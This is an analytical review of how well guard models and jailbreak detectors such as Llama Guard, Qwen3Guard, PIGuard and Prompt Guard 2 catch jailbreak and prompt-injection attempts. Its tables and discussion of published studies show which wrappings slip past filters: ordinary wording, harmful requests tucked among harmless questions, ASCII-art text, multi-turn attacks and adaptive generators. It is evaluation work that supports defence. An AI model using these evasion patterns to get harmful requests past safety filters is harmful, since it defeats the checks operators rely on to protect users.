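Detectors can also become outdated as new jailbreaks appear. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This was a fairly easy test, because people had written the jailbreaks without trying to evade the detector. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks also reused 76 texts with different harmful requests inserted, so many of the same texts probably appeared in both training and testing.

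### Ten guard models on new prompts

Young tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 of them public. The public prompts are 100 plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 700 jailbreak prompts from two other collections and 500 ordinary messages to an assistant. The other 145 were written for the study. A guard was supposed to flag 135 of these and allow 10, and more than half of the 135 present the request as research or corporate business.

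The table shows accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly, for the nine guard models with a published breakdown. The last two columns show detection rates calculated from Young's other figures.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall in points | Detection, public | Detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
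| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 83–85% | 37–44% |
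| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

The fall in accuracy can be misleading because 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with 7% of the new ones. A tool that never flagged anything would be 38% accurate on the public prompts and 7% accurate on the new ones, a fall of almost 32 points.

The detection rates avoid this problem and still show a large drop. Qwen3Guard flagged 767 of the 935 harmful prompts (82.0%). It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those can be benign, so it flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. It therefore flagged between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones, which means its detection rate was at least 53 points lower on the new harmful prompts than on the public ones.

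For Llama Guard 3 8B, the 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from a change in the mix of prompts. It detected roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public set and the new one. Granite Guardian 3.2's detection rate also held steady, at about 50%, but it failed to clear a third of the benign prompts. Young suggests that it might suit operators who expect unfamiliar attacks. However, that many errors on benign prompts would make it a poor choice for most services.

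Young also summarises the results as "detection rates" of 54–91% on public categories and 3–50% on new ones, but these ranges appear to mix two kinds of figure. The 91% is Qwen3Guard's accuracy on the public set, including benign prompts, while the 3% matches the average for all the guards on business-framed prompts.

### Harder, more ambiguous or merely unfamiliar?

The error rate was 96.8% on the 28 business-framed prompts and 76.6% on the 47 research-framed prompts. If nine models were tested, as the published percentages suggest, they gave 8 correct verdicts out of 252 on the business-framed prompts. Llama Guard 3 1B gave seven of these, so the other eight models apparently detected only one prompt between them.

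Most of the other new categories contain only ten prompts, so a single prompt changes a guard's rate by ten percentage points. Young gives a margin of error of about eight points for the whole new set, which is small compared with Qwen3Guard's fall. But that margin doesn't account for how the prompts were chosen, and they were written in styles that Young expected to succeed.

Some of the new prompts are not clearly harmful. One published example is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and another is a bereaved customer's request for a late refund. Allowing a prompt in these categories counts as an error by the guard. Young reports close agreement between the people who labelled the set, so the labels aren't arbitrary. But many of the prompts seem to test whether a customer service assistant should comply, which general guard models aren't trained to decide.

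Many of the public jailbreak prompts may not contain a harmful request. Of Young's 800 harmful public prompts, 500 come from the collection of user-shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues compiled. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in that collection and found 866 general-purpose jailbreaks with no harmful request inserted and only 72 with one. Many of the rest were role-plays written for a single purpose. Llama Guard checks for harmful subjects, so it could reasonably allow a jailbreak that contains no harmful request, which may help explain its low detection rate on the public set.

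Qwen3Guard can flag the same text under its jailbreak category. The new prompts are mostly polite requests in a professional setting and contain little jailbreak wording. Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall may therefore reflect the change in the kind of prompt as much as any overlap with its training data. Young acknowledges that the test can't prove such overlap.

Qwen3Guard's rate dropped much less on Waibl and colleagues' new prompts, which were also unfamiliar but clearly harmful. Unfamiliarity alone therefore seems to lower this tool's rate by a few points, and the rest of the gap in Young's results probably comes from indirect or ambiguous wording. This makes memorisation of public prompts less likely to be the main cause, but it shouldn't reassure operators much, since attackers can also ask indirectly.

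### Changing the guard's instruction

A guard model might do badly on a test because it received its instructions in the wrong format. Young checked this by running five of the models with seven instruction formats. Across all 1,445 prompts, accuracy varied by 1.0 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 1.2 for Granite Guardian 3.3, 3.3 for Llama Guard 3 1B, 6.8 for Nemotron and 20.7 for ShieldGemma 2B. ShieldGemma scored 63.2% with its own format, 48.6% with a minimal one and 69.3% with one written for Prompt Guard.

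The new prompts are a tenth of the total, so a ten-point change in accuracy on them would move Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy by only one point. The format could therefore have had a moderate effect on the new prompts, but it is very unlikely to explain a 57-point fall.

Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, Nemotron in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Young describes this as a way for a safety tool to generate harmful content, but in most systems the guard's output goes to the operator's software and never reaches the user. The practical risk depends on whether that software allows or blocks a prompt when it receives no verdict.

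### Documented chatbot failures

Deployed chatbots provide another source of unfamiliar material. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 conversations documented well enough to use. They rewrote the chatbot's side of each one to remove the failure, then tested ten moderation systems and three general models on both the original and the safe versions.

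The table shows the results, with false-positive rates calculated from the 68 safe conversations. (Le Jeune and colleagues' own "FPR" column instead gives the share of a system's flags that were wrong.)

| System | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 4% |
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75% | 3% |
| LangChain evaluator | 69% | 12% |
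| Lakera | 56% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 50% | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral moderation | 43% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 35% | 18% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 12% | 0% |
| Perspective | 10% | 0% |

With so few conversations, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The test also favours systems that can't process a whole conversation. For these systems, the researchers checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages in the unsafe version, but only the chatbot's messages in the safe version. A flag on the user's message could therefore count as a detection but never as a false positive.

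These failures have little in common with generated jailbreak prompts. Only 15% of the incidents involved intentional abuse, while 76% came from flaws in the model, and misinformation was the most common hazard. In one case, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. A moderation tool would need information about who she is to identify that as false, and most tools have no category for false statements.

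Le Jeune and colleagues gave the general models a list of the hazards in their dataset, whereas the moderation systems used their own categories. Some of the incidents also made international news, so the general models' training data may have covered them. The results can help a company judge whether a moderation tool would prevent embarrassing chatbot errors, but they don't show how well the tool would detect a deliberately disguised harmful request.

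### Fixed prompts and adaptive generators

All of these tests use fixed prompts, so a tool's verdict on one prompt has no effect on the next. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines an adaptive attack as one that revises its attempts after observing their results against the deployed defence. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, PAIR and TAP adapted to the target model but not to the filters, so their prompts did not depend on the filters' verdicts.

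A fixed set usually overstates how well a tool would do against a generator that adapts to it. Suppose that *k* versions of a harmful request would all get an answer from the target model, and that the tool flags version *i* with probability *d*ᵢ. A test that picks versions at random measures the average probability. A generator that has found the tool's weakest point faces only the lowest one, which can't be higher than the average:

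min(*d*₁, …, *d*ₖ) ≤ (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

If the tool always flags nine of ten versions and always misses the tenth, its detection rate on the fixed set is 90%. The rate falls to zero against a generator that has found the tenth version and uses only that one. Real generators search imperfectly, so the rate will often fall between the two.

The detection rate on a fixed set is therefore an upper estimate, but only for similar requests and the same threshold. A crude generator might write prompts that are easier to detect than those in the test set. Harmless prompts labelled as harmful can also make the measured rate too low, as may have happened with some of Young's prompts. Operators can limit repeated attempts or suspend accounts, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from the tool's verdicts.

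Experiments with adaptive attacks suggest that the difference can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 published defences they tested, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. In the prompt injection study, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat, including a detector called PIGuard. These results are good evidence that fixed tests overstate protection, but they can't be converted into detection rates for harmful requests, because the defences in the prompt injection study protect AI agents from hijacking and many of the 12 others are not separate moderation tools.

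## Do the tools react to the request or to its form?

Dedicated jailbreak detectors react mainly to a prompt's form, while general models used as filters react mainly to the request inside it. A tool that relies on form flags harmless requests written like jailbreaks and misses harmful requests in ordinary wording. Generated jailbreak prompts can get past such a tool because a language model can disguise a harmful request in fluent, ordinary prose.

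### How a detector learns the form

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on jailbreak prompts from internet forums and on harmless questions to a chatbot. Nearly every jailbreak prompt contains a role-play or an order to ignore earlier instructions, and almost none of the harmless questions do. The classifier could separate the two groups by recognising harm or by recognising jailbreak wording, and either rule would score almost perfectly on the training data. The two rules would give different results only on the kinds of prompt missing from that data, which are shown in the last two rows below.

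| Prompt | Rule based on harm | Rule based on form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, ordinary wording | allow | allow |
| Harmful request, jailbreak wording | flag | flag |
| Harmless request, jailbreak wording | allow | flag (false positive) |
| Harmful request, ordinary wording | flag | allow (miss) |

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines a detector that judges whether a jailbreak succeeded by how often certain words occur in the model's answer. The detector is simple enough to inspect, and it gave much of its weight to instructional phrasing. Another heavily weighted term was apparently left over from data processing. The detector mistook a reply about a threatening message for a successful jailbreak because the reply sounded like instructions.

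Larger classifiers can take similar shortcuts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes further training of Prompt Guard 2 on prompt injections hidden in several kinds of text. As the detector caught more of the attacks hidden in Wikipedia text, its false-positive rate on Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other kind of text stayed at or below 3%. The detector therefore probably caught many of the additional attacks by treating Wikipedia text as suspicious.

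Single words can also trigger a flag. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in prompt injections, and *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that its creators attribute the resulting false positives to this kind of shortcut. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite guard model flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4 from 0% to 2.7%, which is only three or four prompts each. A few suspicious words therefore have a small effect on most guard models, but a complete jailbreak wrapper is a harder test.

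### The same wrapping on harmless requests

Waibl and colleagues tested this by wrapping 720 plain requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, using the same set of 13 techniques. Five of the techniques place the request in an invented scenario, and each request gets at most one of these five, so it has up to nine versions. The full set has 6,406 prompts.

Language models wrote the scenarios, the translations into less common languages and the harmless questions that surround some of the requests. One technique disguises individual words, and a model chose which ones. Ordinary code produced most of the other versions. The researchers left out prompts refined against a particular target, so the invented scenarios are the prompts in this set that most resemble the output of PAIR or TAP.

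Waibl and colleagues used three more collections. One contains 9,069 prompts that combine building blocks from a library of 148, such as a fictional setting or a change of tense. The other two are public. One has 1,364 of the user-shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues gathered, and the other has 2,210 prompts from WildJailbreak, the collection that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*. All the collections except the user-shared one include harmless requests in jailbreak form, which Waibl and colleagues label benign.

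On those harmless requests, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for five dedicated detectors and 14.2% for 14 general models. The table shows all the detectors and some of the general models. The table's first pair of rates are averages across the collections, and the second pair covers only the 6,406 prompts with matched wrapping. Prompt Guard 2's detection rate in the second pair is calculated from its results for each technique.

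| Tool | Kind | Detection, average | False positives, average | Detection, matched set | False positives, matched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | detector | 95% | 82% | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 91% | 16% | 84% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 88% | 15% | 83% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | general model | 82% | 8% | 72% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 78% | 14% | 76% | 17% |
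| PIGuard | detector | 73% | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral Large 3 | general model | 68% | 6% | 65% | 8% |
| LLM Guard | detector | 63% | 50% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general model | 61% | 8% | 63% | 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | detector | 52% | 31% | 18% | 13% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | detector | 44% | 26% | 14% | 12% |

Lakera Guard had the highest average detection rate, 95.3%, but it flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.2's detection rate was about five points lower, and it flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests.

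PIGuard and LLM Guard are the clearest cases of reacting to form. In the matched set, where harmful and harmless prompts have the same kinds of wrapping but ask for different things, the two tools' verdicts had almost no relation to whether the request was harmful. PIGuard flagged 54% of the harmful prompts and 52% of the harmless ones, while LLM Guard flagged slightly more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

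Results on the two public collections follow the same pattern. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 93% of the user-shared jailbreaks, but its average implies a rate of only about 44% on WildJailbreak, whose harmful prompts a language model wrote. GPT-5.2 flagged 84% of the user-shared prompts and 99% of those in WildJailbreak. Piet and colleagues found that many user-shared jailbreaks are templates with no harmful request inserted, so a model asked about harm has some reason to allow them. Prompt Guard 2 had the advantage of familiar wording on the user-shared prompts, and it may have seen the same public templates in training.

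General models respond to form too, though less strongly. GPT-5.2 flagged 32% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. In the collection of combined building blocks, every harmless prompt contains the same sentence, so any change in the false-positive rate comes from the wrapping. Between prompts with one building block and those with three or more, the median rate rose from 3% to 23% for general models and from 52% to 77% for detectors. Because only one sentence was tested, the exact rates could differ for other requests.

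### Which wrappings hide the request

The next table gives median rates for each type of wrapping in the matched set. A tool that reacted only to form would have equal rates on harmful and harmless requests.

| Wrapping | Detectors, harmful | Detectors, harmless | General models, harmful | General models, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 55% | 43% | 91% | 2% |
| Less common language | 17% | 8% | 80% | 0% |
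| Structured data | 89% | 82% | 96% | 44% |
| Text drawn as a picture | 43% | 44% | 10% | 1% |
| Altered words | 38% | 51% | 91% | 1% |
| Added nonsense string | 10% | 4% | 91% | 0% |
| Invented scenario | 71% | 70% | 86% | 17% |
| Among harmless questions (two versions) | 6–7% | 1–5% | 89–92% | 1% |

The detectors' two rates are close in nearly every row. The invented scenarios are particularly relevant because a language model wrote them, and the detectors' median rates on them are 71% and 70%. General models flagged 86% of the harmful scenarios and 17% of the harmless ones, so they evidently used the request as well as the story around it.

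Detectors did worst when a plainly worded harmful request appeared among harmless questions. PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 7% of these prompts, while general models found the harmful request about 90% of the time. The request is still readable, but nothing around it resembles a familiar jailbreak.

Of the 19 tools, 17 detected less than half of the prompts whose text was drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters, and the median detection rate was 11.6%. LLM Guard and PIGuard caught 100% and 90%, but they also flagged 100% and 88% of the harmless pictures. The general models probably detected few of these prompts because they could not read the text. A target model might not be able to read it either, in which case a miss would do little damage. Waibl and colleagues tested only the filters, so they can't say how many of the missed prompts would have worked.

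Structured data produced the most false positives among general models. Some of these wrappers explicitly order the model to drop its safety rules, and a model could reasonably call such a text harmful whatever the user then asks. The general models differed sharply on encoded text. GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of the harmful encoded prompts and none of the harmless ones, so it must have decoded at least some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 98% of the harmful ones and 81% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's separate safety classifier probably caused most of those false positives, since any prompt it blocks is counted here as a "harmful" verdict.

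These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the detectors because the researchers asked the general models whether each prompt was harmful, which is also how they labelled the data. By Meta's definition, Prompt Guard 2 may be right to pass a translated or encoded request.

### Prompt injection rewards attention to form

The detectors do much better when a prompt's form makes it an attack. A prompt injection counts as an attack even if the instruction it inserts is harmless. Waibl and colleagues tested the detectors on two public collections with a total of 462 injections and 1,766 benign prompts.

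| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 2.6% |

The third row shows the best general model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, detected about a third of the injections. The instruction to the general models was still about harm, so it gave little reason to flag an order to do something innocuous. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction written for injections might narrow the gap, but they didn't try one. Both collections are also public, and a detector's developers may have trained on them.

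PIGuard wrongly flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak form, but only 0.3% of the benign prompts in the injection test. Depending on which result they saw, an operator would think PIGuard either almost never raises a false alarm or is unusable.

Guard models that look for harmful content are weaker at detecting injections. Wang and colleagues tested several on 203 samples from one of the same collections and found that their ability to filter out injections was modest at best. However, none of the injections made a guard stop performing its task and print something unrelated.

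### Harmful requests in ordinary wording

Wang and colleagues also ran attacks that a form-based detector should miss. The table shows the share of attacks on Llama-3-8B flagged by the first version of Prompt Guard and by WildGuard, a guard model that classifies content, when each read only the prompt. LLM-Fuzzer varies hand-written jailbreak templates. ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread a harmful aim over several turns of conversation, and X-Teaming uses cooperating models that adjust their plan during the attack.

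| Attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| User-shared jailbreaks | 100% | 97% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 92% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 58% | 98% |
| TAP | 6% | 94% |
| DrAttack | 6% | 50% |
| ActorAttack | 0.5% | 24% |
| X-Teaming | 0% | 2% |

Prompt Guard flagged all 1,000 user-shared prompts but only 6% of TAP's, which an attacker model writes anew each time. WildGuard flagged 94% of TAP's prompts, so most of them must still have contained recognisably harmful content. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming generated new prompts for each run, so the two tools did not classify identical text in those rows, but this can't plausibly explain the 88-point gap on TAP. In Xin and colleagues' configuration, Prompt Guard flagged nearly everything, including benign prompts.

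Tools that recognise harmful content also miss attacks. WildGuard missed half the DrAttack prompts and nearly all the X-Teaming ones. When an attacker works towards a harmful aim gradually, a single message may contain neither jailbreak wording nor an obviously harmful request, so the tool has to assess where the conversation is heading. X-Teaming still succeeded 95% of the time when WildGuard could also read the model's answers.

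### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Content-based tools can also react to a prompt's wording rather than to the request, since a harmless question can contain words associated with harm. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The prompt resembles a request for help with theft, but the answer would normally make the purpose clear.

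Wang and colleagues tested three guard models both on the prompt alone and on the prompt with the target's answer. One of them, GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning before reaching a verdict. The table shows the average success rate of nine attacks on each of two targets with each guard in place. Without any guard, the rates were 24% for Llama-3-8B and 65% for Vicuna-13B.

| Guard model | Llama-3-8B, prompt alone | Llama-3-8B, with answer | Vicuna-13B, prompt alone | Vicuna-13B, with answer |
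|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 19.2% |

Reading the answer as well as the prompt did not stop more attacks overall. Attack success rates are the fairer way to compare the two setups, because Wang and colleagues' pass rates count different things in each. With the prompt alone, the pass rate includes prompts that the target model then refused. With the answer too, it equals the attack success rate for every attack, so refused attempts evidently don't count as passes. The fall in WildGuard's pass rate on Llama-3-8B, from 35% to 16%, therefore does not by itself show that reading the answer stopped more attacks.

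The averages hide large differences between attacks. On Vicuna-13B, LLM-Fuzzer succeeded 1% of the time when WildGuard checked only the prompt and 41% when it checked the prompt and answer together. With DrAttack, the rates were 33% and 9%. GuardReasoner's results follow the same pattern. LLM-Fuzzer's templates are easy to recognise in the prompt, whereas DrAttack's fragments look harmless until the target puts them together in its answer. An operator who runs both checks could stop attacks that one of them misses, although Wang and colleagues didn't report results for that combination.

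Reading the answer helped more clearly with false positives. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, WildGuard's false-positive rate was above 10% with the prompt alone and below 5% with the answer. The published scores are on a scale from the best tool to the worst, which flagged 22.1% of these prompts. If the best tool flagged almost none, the scores correspond to a drop from about 12% to 2% for WildGuard, from 10% to 2% for GuardReasoner and from 5% to 1% for Llama Guard. These prompts are plainly worded questions, so the improvement may be different for harmless requests in jailbreak form.

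### When the form is reason enough to block

A jailbreak wrapper may itself be a good reason to block a prompt. Someone who wants a recipe rarely orders the model to drop its safety rules first, and a harmless request inside a known jailbreak may be an attacker's trial run. Wrappers do correlate with attacks, and *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small classifier beat general moderation tools by using cues such as role-play framing. If wrappers are grounds for blocking, many of the detectors' "false positives" are correct decisions.

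Whether an operator can afford that policy depends on how often honest users write in ways that resemble a jailbreak. If *q* is the share of harmless prompts with such a form, *f*₁ the false-positive rate on those prompts and *f*₀ the rate on the rest, then:

overall false-positive rate = *q f*₁ + (1 − *q*) *f*₀

As an illustration, we can use PIGuard's rates of 58.5% for *f*₁ and 0.3%, from the injection test, for *f*₀. The overall rate is then 0.36% if one harmless prompt in a thousand resembles a jailbreak, and 3.2% if one in twenty does.

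A bank's customer service assistant could probably refuse encoded text and role-play with almost no harm to the bank, because customers have little reason to send either. The same goes for other services with a single narrow purpose, unless that purpose involves role-play, as clinical training with simulated patients might.

People use a general assistant to write fiction, convert file formats and decode text, so a filter that blocks these forms would block ordinary work. Blocking requests because of their language is even worse. LLM Guard flagged 36% of the harmless requests that Waibl and colleagues had translated into less common languages, and Lakera Guard flagged 20%. People who normally write in those languages could have their harmless requests flagged too.

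The case for blocking text based on its form is strongest when an AI agent reads outside text, such as web pages or emails, because that text shouldn't contain instructions to the agent, even harmless ones. Even here, single words are a poor guide. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained to resist injections refused about 70% of 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" and "override". One sample was a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing versions of code. The agent relied on the model's training rather than a separate filter, but a filter that relied on the same words would make similar mistakes.

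In all these deployments, the argument justifies only the flags on harmless requests. It doesn't address harmful requests in ordinary wording, so a bank that blocks every role-play would still need a second tool to recognise requests for help with fraud.

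## Does a more capable base model detect more?

A larger base model usually makes a better filter if the training data and the false-positive rate stay the same. Available filters differ in both, so a small guard model sometimes beats a large one. More capable general-purpose models mostly raise fewer false alarms and don't catch many more attacks. The capabilities of the model that writes the jailbreak prompts and the model that the filter protects also matter, but researchers have measured those effects much less.

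### Five sizes of the same classifier

The cleanest test is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained filters from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same amount of training data and the same settings for each. At a fixed false-positive rate, detection rose consistently with model size.

The test prompts were generated jailbreak attempts that combined known attack methods with ciphers, translation and rewording by a language model. Sharma and colleagues discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the prompts that filters missed were unlikely to have become harmless. They also kept a separate set of 5,681 attempts that used only techniques missing from the filters' training data. Among filters that read the prompt, those built on larger models lost less accuracy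 on these unfamiliar attempts, which suggests that size helps a filter recognise a request in a disguise it hasn't seen.

This is good evidence for a narrow case, because every attempt was built from one of ten questions about chemical weapons and all five models came from one series. The company that makes the filters also ran the test.

### Two tests that disagree

Young found that the smaller model did better than the larger one in two families of guard models, and concluded that safety classification may not benefit from size as other language tasks do. *TRACE* tested the same four models and found that the larger one did better in both families.

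| Guard model | Accuracy, Young | F1 on prompts, TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 49.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 60.5% |

The gaps in Young's test are too large to be chance, as the margins of error are about 2.5 points. Young suggests that larger models may memorise the patterns of public benchmarks while smaller ones learn more general rules, but the results don't support this for ShieldGemma. If the 9B model had memorised public prompts, it should have done better than the 2B model on those and worse on new ones, but it was about nine points less accurate on the public prompts and two points more accurate on the new ones.

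For Llama Guard, false-positive rates explain much more of the difference between the models. The 1B model detected 57.6% of Young's harmful prompts but also flagged 35.9% of the benign ones. The 8B model detected 21.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.7% of the benign ones. About 65% of the prompts were harmful, so the model that flagged more had the higher accuracy. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the same rates would give the 1B model an accuracy of 64% and the 8B model 97%.

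In the third family in Young's test, unlike the other two, the larger model did better on both measures. Granite Guardian 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, detected 77.1% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the benign ones. Version 3.2, with 5 billion, detected 49.9% and wrongly flagged 34.3%. The larger model is also a newer version, so size may not be the reason it did better.

### Comparing models at the same false-positive rate

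A guard model that is better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones can still detect fewer harmful prompts if its threshold is set higher. In an invented example, a small and a large guard model score each prompt. Both models' scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores for harmful prompts follow a curve of the same width, centred on 1.5 for the small model and 2 for the large one, so the large model separates the two groups better. The developer flags prompts that score above 1 on the small model and above 2 on the large one.

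| Model | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 69% | 16% |
| Large | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Large | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The large model's detection rate is 19 percentage points lower than the small model's at the default thresholds, but 15 points higher when both have the same false-positive rate. On a test set with the same share of harmful prompts as Young's, the small model would have an accuracy of 74% and the large model 67% at the default thresholds, so comparing accuracy at these thresholds would also miss the large model's advantage.

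The same reasoning can be applied to published rates. If *d* is a model's detection rate and *f* its false-positive rate, then under the bell-curve assumption its detection rate at another false-positive rate, *f*′, would be:

*d*′ = Φ(*z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*) + *z*(*f*′))

Here, Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *z* is its inverse. The difference *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*) measures how far apart the model places harmful and harmless prompts. In the example, it is 1.5 for the small model and 2 for the large one.

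The next table applies the formula to two pairs of models from Young and three from Waibl and colleagues. In each pair, the second model is larger or newer. The last column estimates how much the second model would detect if it had the first model's false-positive rate.

| Pair | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Second model, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B and 8B | 57.6%, 21.8% | 35.9%, 2.7% | 78% |
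| ShieldGemma, 2B and 9B | 44.9%, 32.2% | 5.7%, 4.1% | 38% |
| Ministral, 3B and 14B | 74.4%, 68.3% | 29.3%, 9.7% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet, 4.5 and 4.6 | 76.6%, 77.7% | 25.6%, 14.4% | 88% |
| GPT, 5.2 and 5.4 | 90.5%, 86.4% | 15.9%, 12.5% | 89% |

After the adjustment, the larger Llama Guard and Ministral models perform much better than the smaller ones, as does the newer Claude Sonnet compared with the older one. The two GPT models perform about equally well. ShieldGemma is the only pair in which the smaller model still performs clearly better.

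These estimates are rough because real scores may not follow a bell curve, the general models have no threshold to adjust, and the Llama Guard figure is extrapolated from a false-positive rate of 2.7% to one of 35.9%. The adjustment is mainly useful for showing which reversals could come from differences in strictness alone.

Another possible cause of ShieldGemma's reversal is the format of its instructions. In Young's test, changing the format moved the 2B model's accuracy by far more than the 7.7-point gap between the two sizes, but Young did not run that check on the 9B model. *TRACE* doesn't settle the question, because its result for the 2B model looks wrong. It reports a precision well below the model's detection rate, and therefore below its F1 score of 49%. Yet the rates it gives for another guard, PolyGuard 8B, imply that about 53% of the prompts were unsafe, so ShieldGemma 2B's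 flags were correct less often than random flags would have been. An unsuitable instruction format could explain this.

### General models mostly gain fewer false alarms

Waibl and colleagues tested six pairs of general models on jailbreak prompts, with both models in each pair from the same family. The more capable model had a lower false-positive rate in five of the six pairs, but in three of those five it also had a lower detection rate. They conclude that greater capability reduces false alarms but not misses.

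These results describe how the models behave under one fixed instruction, which is what an operator experiences. The more capable models may still be better at recognising attacks. Ministral 14B flagged a third as many harmless requests as the 3B version, while its detection rate was only six points lower. A stricter threshold would normally lose more detection for the same reduction in false alarms. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms might recover the lost detection by rewording the instruction, though Waibl and colleagues didn't test this on jailbreak prompts.

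The exception is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The 20b version detected 67.3% of the jailbreak prompts, while the 120b version detected 88.2% but had a higher false-positive rate. Greater strictness might explain part of that gain, but it can't explain the results on plain prompts, where the 120b version detected over 30 percentage points more and both versions had almost no false positives. The 20b version often gave no verdict and may have been too weak to do the task reliably. Once a model can follow the instruction and read the request, extra capability may bring smaller gains.

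Capability predicts detection even less well across companies. On the jailbreak prompts, Anthropic's and Mistral's models had detection rates 13 to 16 points lower than OpenAI's. On plain prompts, the very small Ministral 3B had a rate almost 19 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet can understand a plain request for something harmful, so its low rate must reflect its threshold for flagging prompts.

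### Which prompts need the larger guard

Overall scores can hide that two guards make different mistakes. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama Guard 3 1B and 8B on the test part of WildGuardMix, the dataset created for the guard model WildGuard. The 1B model had an F1 score of 67.0% and the 8B model 70.5%. An ideal system that used the 8B model's verdict only when the 1B model was wrong and the 8B model was right would have scored 81.0%, and would have needed the 8B model for 5.09% of the items.

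The ideal system beats the 8B model by more than ten points, so the 8B model must have misclassified many items that the 1B model got right. This helps explain why either model can score higher depending on the test, since each test has its own mix of the items on which they differ.

Some of the larger model's corrections remove false alarms. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The 1B model labelled the exchange harmful, while the 8B model labelled it safe.

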